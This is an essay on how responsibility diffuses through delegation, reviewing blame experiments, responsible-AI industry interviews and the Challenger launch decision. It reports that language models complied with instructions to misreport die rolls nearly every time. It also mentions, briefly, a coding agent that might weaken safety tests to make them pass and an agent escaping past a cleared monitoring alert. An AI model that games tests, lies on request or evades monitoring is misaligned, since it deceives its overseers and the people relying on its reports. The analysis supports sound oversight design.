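In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whom the victims of an unfair decision hold responsible. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for the two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the receivers could give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the other players.

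The main version had 144 participants. The averages show why A might want to delegate:

| What happened | A's points at first | Points the receiver took from A | What A had left | Points the receiver took from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chose the fair division | 5 | 0.19 | 4.81 | 0.15 |
| A chose the unfair division | 9 | 4.27 | 4.73 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose fairly | 5 | 0.24 | 4.76 | 0.20 |
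| A delegated and B chose unfairly | 9 | 1.31 | 7.69 | 3.96 |

Punishment wiped out the whole gain for an A who made the unfair choice directly, but an A who let B make it kept most of the gain. Delegating was risky, because 60% of the Bs who got the choice were fair, but it still left A with an average of 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76 = 5.93 points, over a point more than either direct choice. B also had little reason to be fair, since an unfair B ended up with 5.04 points after punishment and a fair one with 4.80.

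The participants seem to have understood this. When receivers could punish, 56% of the As delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment, where A could simply take the 9 points. Bartling and Fischbacher also had 96 students play ten rounds in changing groups. The share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, while the receivers kept sparing them.

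In this game, blame shifted from one person to another, but the total did not fall. Receivers took about 5.0 points from A and B together when A was openly unfair, and about 5.3 when B made the unfair choice for him.

To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility. It gives each player a share according to how much their move raised the probability of the unfair result. We can work it out from the choices people made in the main version:

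1. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair division was 39%.
2. Once A had delegated, it was 40%, because 40% of the Bs chose unfairly.
3. Once B had chosen unfairly, it was 100%.

A contributed 1 percentage point of the 61-point rise in probability and B contributed 60, so A's share of the responsibility is about 2%. Across the experiments, this kind of measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal payoffs or on players' intentions.

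The measure may describe how people assign blame, but it is a poor guide to how they should. A looks almost innocent only because the measure compares delegating with what players typically did. Compared with choosing the fair division, which A could have done, delegating raised the chance of harm from zero to 40%. By the same measure, an executive would look almost innocent in a company where everyone leaves hard decisions to subordinates, since one more executive doing so would seem to change nothing. Thompson would ask instead what the executive knew and what else she could have done. The receivers in Zurich also punished A somewhat more than the measure would predict. About a quarter of the points they took from the pair came from the A who had delegated.

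### When part of the blame disappears

In another version of the experiment, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. If the die picked the unfair division, A was the only person who could have prevented it, but receivers took only 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose unfairly himself. They took slightly more from B, who had no say but profited from the division (0.68 points, up from 0.35). The total taken from A and B still fell by about a quarter, so not all of the blame A avoided shifted to B.

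Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a similar loss with a human intermediary. The first player had $10 to split with a receiver, but could instead "sell" the right to split it to the intermediary, who couldn't refuse the sale or the price. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings.

If the first player sold the game for the full $10, the intermediary had no money to share and no decision to make, so the receiver got nothing, just as if the first player had kept the $10 directly. Even so, the fourth player took $4.30 on average from people who sold for $10, compared with $5.22 from people who openly kept it. The gap was smaller at $9 and almost gone at $7, so using an intermediary protected first players most when they behaved worst.

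One possible explanation is that punishers forgot the intermediary already had $5 and thought the first player was doing a poor person a favour. Coffman tested this by looking only at cases where the first player left the other two a dollar or nothing to share, and the difference remained. But when he framed the choice as taking money instead of keeping it, using a third party made no reliable difference.

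All 64 participants played every role. Those who sold the game when they had the chance seemed to punish selling less harshly than the others did, though the evidence for this is weak. If the pattern holds more widely, company directors, many of whom have spent their careers delegating, may find it easy to excuse an executive who did the same.

### "Somebody else would have done it"

Thompson rejects this excuse, but it can still change what people do. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) measured how much by offering 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, which saved some of them.

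Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member could take €10 or refuse it, and if anyone took it, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every group's mice died.

Suppose a participant values €10 at 1 and, on the same scale, counts the deaths of eight mice as a moral harm of *c*. He thinks there is a probability *p* that all seven others will refuse the money. His own choice affects whether the mice die only in that case, so taking the money adds an expected moral harm of *p* × *c*. If he cares only about consequences, he takes it whenever *p* × *c* is no more than 1.

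Someone who knows that the decision is entirely his has a *p* of 1, and refuses the €10 if the mice matter more to him. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse takes the money unless the mice matter more to him than €100. His values haven't changed, but he now has a reason to act against them. Participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter were much more likely to take the money, which fits this account. Falk and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if each had been deciding alone.

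Every mouse died, but under this rule nearly all of them would have died even if people had acted as they did when alone. People refused 54% of the time when alone, and at that rate the chance of all eight refusing would be under 1%. Individual behaviour changed much less than the death of every mouse suggests, and the change was only just statistically significant.

A second experiment with 481 people gave stronger evidence. Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% in groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. In groups where people chose one after another and knew what earlier members had done, 72.1% took it. Once someone had destroyed the donation, almost everyone after them took the money, which was sensible because refusing could no longer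 help the children.

The people who went first in these groups could still hope to set an example. In the first round, 43.3% of them took the money. Nearly all the groups lost their donation, and when the experimenters unexpectedly repeated the game, 76.7% of the first movers took the money.

In a company, this situation arises when any of several engineers could do a task. Suppose a manager wants someone to switch off a safeguard that is slowing down a training run. If one engineer declines, the manager can ask another, until someone agrees. Each engineer may believe, perhaps correctly, that refusing would achieve nothing. The company can change this by making one named engineer responsible for the safeguard and requiring her agreement to switch it off. The probability *p* that her refusal would keep the safeguard on is then close to 1.

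Some people refuse even when they think it won't change the outcome. In the charity experiment, 3 of the 17 participants who were certain their choice would make no difference still gave up the money. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping hide Enron's losses, later said that the company would have found someone else to do his job if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him.

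### Giving a machine rules, examples or a goal

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which cheating is easy. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning 1 US cent for a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents for a six. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

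Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine do it, and gave it instructions in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number on the die, choose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and about half did. The results were almost the same:

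| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| The machine, following explicit rules | About 75% |
| The machine, learning from chosen examples | About 50% |
| The machine, pursuing a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

The researchers think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid noticing that he has ordered a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But explicit rules also reduced honesty, which the researchers hadn't expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Some people may find it easier to give one order to lie than to lie ten times themselves.

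The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people meant to cheat, because some may have moved the dial a notch or two without thinking of this as lying. The result held when Köbis and colleagues changed the labels to refer only to profit, but that doesn't show what people thought the machine would do.

An instruction at work can be vague in the same way. Suppose a manager tells an AI coding agent to get the safety tests passing by Thursday. The agent could fix the model's behaviour or make the tests easier. If the manager had told it to find out why one test was failing and to leave the pass mark alone, that would have ruled out the second option. The bosses Jackall described gave their human subordinates the vaguer kind of instruction.

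But the evidence is less alarming for instructions in ordinary language, which many employees now use to direct AI systems. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

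The machine agents were more willing than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and the researchers paid them for complying. Humans and machines nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat on every roll, many of the humans reported the true numbers instead, even though it cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other.

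People here refused more readily than most of Milgram's participants, and one likely reason is that they were reading a stranger's written request, with no one in the room telling them to continue. This is closer to the version of Milgram's experiment in which the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

Warnings reduced the machines' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective was a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's request. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity is easier to apply everywhere, but it worked less well. To use specific bans, a company has to anticipate each kind of cheating, which is difficult when it is worried about failures nobody has seen before.

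All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 98% figure may not hold for newer ones. But the warnings changed GPT-4's behaviour more easily than that of the three newer models. A manager who replaces a junior employee with an AI system may also remove someone who would have hesitated, asked what the instruction was for, or refused.

### The person nearest the machine

When a machine does harm, people still look for a human to blame. They may blame the person closest to the system, even if that person had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", and the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car is an example.

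In the die experiment, receivers blamed A, who had chosen to use the die, much more than B, who happened to be in the same group. That is somewhat reassuring, but the receivers could see exactly what A had done. After an accident, the public sees the driver and may never hear about the meeting at which someone decided that one driver was enough. The crumple zone is therefore most likely to form where the decision to automate is hidden and the person watching the machine is easy to identify.

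AI companies now delegate some of their safety work to AI systems, but a person still gives final approval. How much of the work that person can check varies a good deal.

When Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the software for its own tests, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still signed the decision about its abilities, but they were unlikely to read the repaired code. An engineer could read it if she had time, and she could also run the repaired tests on an older model whose abilities the company already knows. A change in the older model's scores would show that the repair had altered more than it should.

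**Criticising the risk assessment.** The same two people sign Anthropic's Risk Report, including the misalignment assessment that Claude reviewed. They can check each point Claude raises against the evidence, but to find points it didn't raise, they need a reviewer who hasn't read its comments.

When OpenAI's automated monitoring of training runs raises an alert, the person on duty has half an hour to examine it, but she can't examine incidents that the monitoring missed. If an agent escapes after she has cleared an alert, the log will include her name, but it may not include the people who decided how sensitive the monitoring should be or how many alerts she should handle in a shift. She could easily become the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

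Prohibiting this kind of delegation would be a mistake, because people miss things too, and no human could read everything that thousands of agents write. Instead, an engineer who signs for repaired test software should state what she checked herself and what she took on trust. If she had no time to check anything, the manager who set the deadline should sign as well.

Delegating to an AI system also has the advantage that it can leave a record of what was asked. A boss who wants a subordinate to cut corners can hint at it and deny it later, but he has to give an AI system its instructions in writing or through settings. After a failure, those instructions could show whether he asked the system to find out if a model was safe or to produce a report saying that it was, but only if the company keeps them and lets someone independent read them.

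### From a few cents to a frontier model

In most of these experiments, people had no good reason to delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher designed theirs so that B knew nothing A didn't know, which meant avoiding punishment was one of the few things A could gain by delegating. An executive who leaves a decision about biological risk to a committee of biologists has a much better reason, since the biologists will probably make a better decision. The experiments show that avoiding blame can be enough to make people delegate, but not how often executives do it for that reason.

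The victims in the games also knew what everyone had done and could respond at once. People harmed by an AI system often won't know who approved it, or even which company was involved. This could make it easier for executives to escape blame, but it could also make them less interested in shifting it, because they would face less blame to begin with.

Money and reputation could make the effect of delegation stronger or weaker inside a company than in these experiments. People who lied about ten die rolls could expect to gain at most about 25 cents. The rewards for launching a model on time are far larger, but so are the possible consequences of a scandal. The students in Zurich also played anonymously, whereas colleagues remember who left them with the blame. And because of vicarious liability, delegating inside a company doesn't usually change who pays damages.

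Some evidence suggests that behaviour in the simplest of these games carries over to ordinary life. According to Köbis and colleagues, people who cheat in the die game are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport, misbehave at school and deceive customers. But these people do the cheating themselves, so the finding is not direct evidence about an executive who leaves a decision to a committee or an engineer who leaves one to a model.

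So the direction of these findings deserves more confidence than the percentages. An AI company could get better numbers by testing its own teams. It could plant a fault in a model and have several teams evaluate that same model with the help of an AI agent. Half the teams would write detailed instructions for the agent, and the other half would set only a goal and a deadline. The company could then count how many teams in each half reported the fault.

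## What do people who build AI systems say about their own responsibility?

In interviews, people who build AI systems usually accept that the systems could do harm, but they often say that preventing it is the job of someone else, such as another team, a customer or a boss. People who do have that job, such as ethics specialists, often say they lack the power to do it properly.

These interviews were with people in real companies, unlike the experiments with dice and dictator games. But they mostly record what people told researchers, who could rarely check it.

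### What 161 studies found

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", a label that covers work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that were based on interviews, surveys or other studies of people working on AI in industry.

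Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most participants came from Western countries. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry. All nine have written papers that met the review's inclusion criteria, so they are partly summarising their own work.

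Some things have improved since studies from 2019 to 2022 found that many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and that a company often tested for bias only because one keen employee pushed for it. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs, routine tests and oversight committees. One researcher, Vaast, interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said AI ethics had come to matter more.

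More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing AI systems. The teams responsible for it are short of staff, and their jobs are often insecure. They have to fit their evaluations into the product teams' timetable, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Even senior people in responsible AI often put their hiring budgets into product development. Some employees burn out, and others avoid the work because they can get more resources elsewhere.

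Some researchers have proposed review boards modelled on those that approve medical experiments, but studies suggest such boards are rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to everyday development.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure the companies themselves. An ethics specialist in almost any company would probably say that the work needs more support. But different researchers kept hearing the same complaint over six years, including after companies had created the new jobs and committees.

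### Trusting that another team has checked

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Product managers set a team's priorities and get its product ready to ship.

Some interviewees did little about responsible use because they assumed that other teams were handling it. One, whom the researchers call Peter, said that a product has to get through many teams and a lot of bureaucracy before it reaches the market. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," he said. This assumption was more common in larger companies with specialised teams, so creating an ethics team may give other employees a reason to stop thinking about ethics.

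Trusting colleagues is reasonable if they have looked at the problem. Peter began his remark with "I guess", which suggests he didn't know whether they had. He could have asked who approved the tool and what they examined.

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) found that the way engineers build software encourages the same assumption. They interviewed 27 people working on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Modern software consists of modules, self-contained parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work. This makes large systems manageable, but it also divides the knowledge needed to foresee harm, because the person who writes a module doesn't know how others will use it and they don't know what went into it.

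What the interviewees said depended on where they worked in the chain:

- A researcher had developed a general method for optimising machine learning models. He could think of no worrying use of it beyond the general ways in which people can abuse machine learning. Another interviewee compared his work to making equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels.
- An engineer built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components. He didn't think it was his job to correct biased output, because any engineer who used his work would know about bias. He placed the "final responsibility" with the client who put the system into service.
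- A technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Each of them has a point, since nobody can list every use of a general method. But the translation engineer was relying on a stranger to fix a problem he knew about, and that stranger might assume he had already fixed it. Widder and Nafus thought such remarks sounded like statements of fact, not attempts to escape blame. That makes the attitude harder to correct, because someone who sincerely believes a problem belongs to the next engineer won't feel negligent. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found that developers left the main responsibility to the user.

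Sometimes only the next person in the chain can check. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to audit its AI system for bias but can't, because another firm holds the sensitive data it needs. Even if the first company's engineers felt more responsible, they still wouldn't have the data.

Widder and Nafus found that people felt more control over harm when they worked closer to a particular use of a system. Concern for reputation also encouraged people to consider harm. One translation engineer was a little worried about his company's logo appearing on a biased system, and a virtual reality firm vetted its customers. Widder and Nafus would rather build on connections between people who each know part of the system than give every engineer a longer checklist.

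Checklists can fail because staff don't use them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. Many of its data scientists ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design form, and one team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

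Nahar and colleagues then gave people stories about surprising and severe harm that their own kind of system might cause. In one, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessibility lift and delays repairs until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who saw such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This is better evidence than most of the field has, because it compares two groups. But the researchers measured what people thought of during a study session, and someone who has thought of a harm may still leave it to another team.

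### Leaving it to management

Engineers and designers often see product managers as gatekeepers they have to convince before anything changes. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as guardrails. They thought their job was to uphold standards that senior management had set, and that the important ethical decisions were made above them. Smith and colleagues ask where this passing of responsibility upward ends.

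Formally, responsibility for safety decisions ends with the chief executive at OpenAI, and with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. But they can only make a decision if somebody sends it to them. The product managers relied on other teams to point out ethical problems, and would pass the decision up if anyone did. The bosses Jackall described pushed the details down. In a company with both habits, top executives may never hear about a question that everyone below them believes they are deciding.

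People who build AI systems have practical reasons for deferring. A product manager can protect private data or ask what went into a model without much help, but an audit takes money and other people's time. In the survey, 46.9% of respondents said they had considered data privacy and acted to protect it. Only 25.4% had audited an AI tool, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Jae, an interviewee, pointed out that promotions depend on shipping products, so someone who stops a launch may also stop a colleague's promotion.

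People were more likely to report taking precautions if their company's leaders were committed to responsible AI and the company had principles and policies on it. Clear incentives were also associated with most of the precautions, especially those that needed money and teamwork. One interviewee said that committed leadership "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about".

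Smith and colleagues found that the odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). They report that a policy made testing about 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 5% of people at companies without a policy did this testing. The odds would be 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, which is between eight and nine times as high as 5%. That is still a large difference, but the estimate is imprecise because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any such testing.

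The survey also doesn't show that the policy caused the testing, because a company that takes attacks on its systems seriously will probably both write a policy and hire testers. Many respondents worked in settings very different from a frontier laboratory. Only half were product managers, more worked in manufacturing or retail than in IT, and anyone who used generative AI in their everyday work could take part. Google funded the research.

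A manager can pass a decision upwards without evading responsibility. If she can't authorise an audit, she has done what her role allows once she asks for one and explains why. She has done less than that if she waits for another team to raise the problem.

*No One to Blame* (2026), a theoretical framework, makes the stronger claim that sharing responsibility between roles, teams or levels can dilute accountability until no one can be identified as answerable. The interviews support a slightly different conclusion, because people could usually say who was responsible but named different people. A company could easily find such disagreements by separately asking everyone involved in a launch who would have to answer for a particular harm, then comparing the answers.

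### The job without the power

Ethics specialists can't easily say that ethics is someone else's job, because it is in their job title, even when they fail to persuade a product manager and the launch goes ahead. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) call these specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for their work inside the company, and argue that they bear the risk of doing so as individuals. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the study, the specialists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, presenting ethics as a way to improve the product and asking teams to involve them earlier.

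Engineers without such a title can end up in a similar position when they object to something. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) let engineers describe their own ethical concerns, which included military uses of their work, instead of asking about a principle such as fairness. The study covers 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful ones often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers conclude that engineers need power, including collective power, to act on ethical problems, and that helping them notice the problems isn't enough.

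Such concerns appear to be common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The research firm RIWI conducted the survey for scholars in Oslo. Regret could mean anything from mild embarrassment to serious guilt, so the figure doesn't show how many thought they should have refused.

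Developers may also have more power than they think. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) drew on interviews with 40 developers and found that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. An engineer who can't cancel a military contract may still choose what data to use or what to record as a failure. In the product managers' survey, about 80% of respondents had taken at least one precaution, and some of these precautions needed nobody's permission. So people who say they had no power over a launch may still have had power over smaller decisions before it.

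*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) warns that relying on individual initiative is unsustainable without institutional support. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies make specific people responsible for outcomes and give them staff, authority over decisions and a way to escalate concerns. They found no proof that this works, but many practitioners said they made more progress when they could point to an outside demand, such as regulation or customers asking for a safer or more transparent product. Regulation helped because companies already listen to their lawyers about legal risk. Arguments about long-term profit can also win support, though researchers in several studies warn that companies then do only as much as their public image requires.

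### What people feel allowed to say

Someone who accepts responsibility for a problem still has to bring it up. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues studied when teams feel they have a "license to critique" in *Power and Play* (2024). They recruited 12 employees from three teams at two companies, plus four activists for comparison. Each group played a card game about what could go wrong with a technology, such as a food delivery robot that meets a blind user or a swarm of locusts. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately about how the game compared with discussions at work.

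Employees could dismiss a concern as "out of scope" without having to say it was wrong. One participant said that when someone brought up the climate impact of large language models, colleagues didn't want to hear it because they had been told to use the models. Another discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but talked about AI replacing workers only with certain colleagues. Others described pressure to move quickly to a technical fix, which leaves little room to ask whether the company should build the system.

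The reaction also depended on who was speaking. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for what she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years' experience seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken instead. Several people said they spoke more freely without a manager in the room, but members of one ethics team played the game with their manager and said they didn't feel censored.

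Checklists can make some concerns easier to raise and others harder. An earlier study that Widder and colleagues discuss found that some workers feared being called troublemakers for raising fairness, and that a checklist could protect them by making the subject official. But a concern missing from the list then looks even less legitimate. OpenAI's expert testers were in roughly this position in April 2025. They felt that a model was slightly off, but the tests that could block a launch mostly covered other problems.

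The game led to broader conversations, but Widder and colleagues doubt that it would change any products. They think it may be more useful for helping people find coworkers who share a concern, which could make it easier to raise the concern together later.

### Would a frontier laboratory be different?

The people who agree to these interviews are not typical. Smith and colleagues found some of their interviewees through others, and suspect that this brought in people who already cared about the subject. If so, indifference is probably more common than it appears from the interviews, as Nahar and colleagues' observations of ordinary meetings also suggest. Companies also choose whether to take part, and many teams that Widder and colleagues approached for the card game were reluctant because their work was sensitive. On the other hand, employees with a grievance have a good reason to volunteer.

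Some of the samples are also very small. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* that companies rarely put ethical guidelines into practice, which agrees with the larger review. But they had only seven interviews and 51 survey responses, collected through their own contacts, professional groups and sites such as Reddit.

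The bigger gap is that most of the research Deng and colleagues reviewed is about older kinds of machine learning, and much of it concerns fairness, privacy or explaining a model's output. They say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build general-purpose models, and call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. An engineer who leaves bias for the next person in the chain to deal with might not do the same with the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

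A frontier laboratory might do better because it trains, tests and releases its own models, so its evaluators can find and question the people who made them. It also has staff whose main job is safety. But its models have uses at least as open-ended as those of the optimisation method in Widder and Nafus's study, and specialised safety teams allowed some product managers to assume that somebody else was checking.

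Many people also join AI companies because they care about safety, but that may not be enough to ensure that their concerns shape what gets built. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. They included police officers, researchers, commercial developers and people from civil society organisations. The interviewees often had genuine ethical commitments, but some of their concerns were still narrowed, postponed or dropped as the systems were developed.

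Ethical choices can look like technical ones. Some features of online escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which features to count affects whom the police investigate, even though it seems like a question about data. A developer who cares deeply about victims could make that choice without noticing that it also affects people who aren't victims.

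## What can an engineer do when asked to ship a system they judge unsafe?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the launch of Challenger the next morning. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the booster's segments. When a booster ignites, each joint flexes open slightly, and the seal has to move within a fraction of a second to close the gap. Rubber hardens in the cold, and the forecast low was 18°F (−8°C). If the first seal moved too slowly, the second might no longer be touching the metal when the gas reached it.

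On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had inspected the boosters afterwards and found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that gas had got past the first one. The engineers expected Challenger's seals to be at about 29°F and recommended not launching below 53°F. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation to NASA managers by telephone, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, backed him.

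The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the call. NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, because he lacked the data he had been trying to get since October.

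Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. According to Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting*, Jerry Mason, the general manager, began by saying they had to make a management decision. One engineer sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the sooty grease. Both men gave up when nobody responded. Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and nobody answered. Then he told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives voted without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

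Lund explained in his testimony why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice the reversal until days later. Nobody could have met that standard. As Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly, five of the seals did not fail on launch day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

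When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers, and that he had done all he could. He wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in a catastrophe. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Contradicting his own managers in front of their biggest customer would have been very hard for Boisjoly, but even briefly saying that he disagreed might have had more effect than the photographs.

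### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

Records in the National Archives convinced the sociologist Diane Vaughan that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions before the Challenger disaster, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had thought it was a typical case of misconduct, in which managers broke the rules under pressure to launch. Engineers couldn't observe the seals in flight, so they examined them afterwards and fixed what had gone wrong. As the shuttle kept coming back, they came to regard damaged seals as an acceptable risk.

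Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Officials acknowledge a sign of danger, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan concluded that no rules were broken and that nobody gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) argues that regulators can use penalties to deter managers who calculate that breaking a rule will pay, but that penalties do little about managers who don't see that anything is wrong.

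Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her. One of the charts he showed that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly despite the erosion, and he said he had been comfortable flying within the range of conditions they had data for. He shared the standard that NASA had come to accept but disagreed about how far it could be extended.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson complains that Vaughan reduces the decision to administrators following bureaucratic habit. Some evidence supports him too. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row without the most senior officials knowing. The silence when Mason asked who else wanted to fly suggests that some of the managers had doubts.

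Both readings can be largely right. Years of tolerated seal damage made the engineers' warning look like an overreaction, and pressure from the customer led managers to override it within half an hour. But the readings suggest different times to object. If managers overrode a clear warning, the time to object was during the private discussion at Thiokol. If Vaughan is right, the better opportunity came years earlier, when someone first treated a damaged seal as normal.

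An AI evaluator can guard against this drift by writing down, before the tests begin, which results would make her oppose a release. She can then compare each new model with those original criteria as well as with the last model. Anthropic had no such criteria for its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Duties without powers

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They may not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and if a client insists, they must withdraw from the project. Members of the IEEE, the society for electrical and electronics engineers, promise to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the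 public.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires its members to report signs of risk and accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act. It also warns that misguided reports can do harm. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the ACM requires the developers to keep reassessing them while people use the system, or not to deploy it, a rule that fits frontier models closely.

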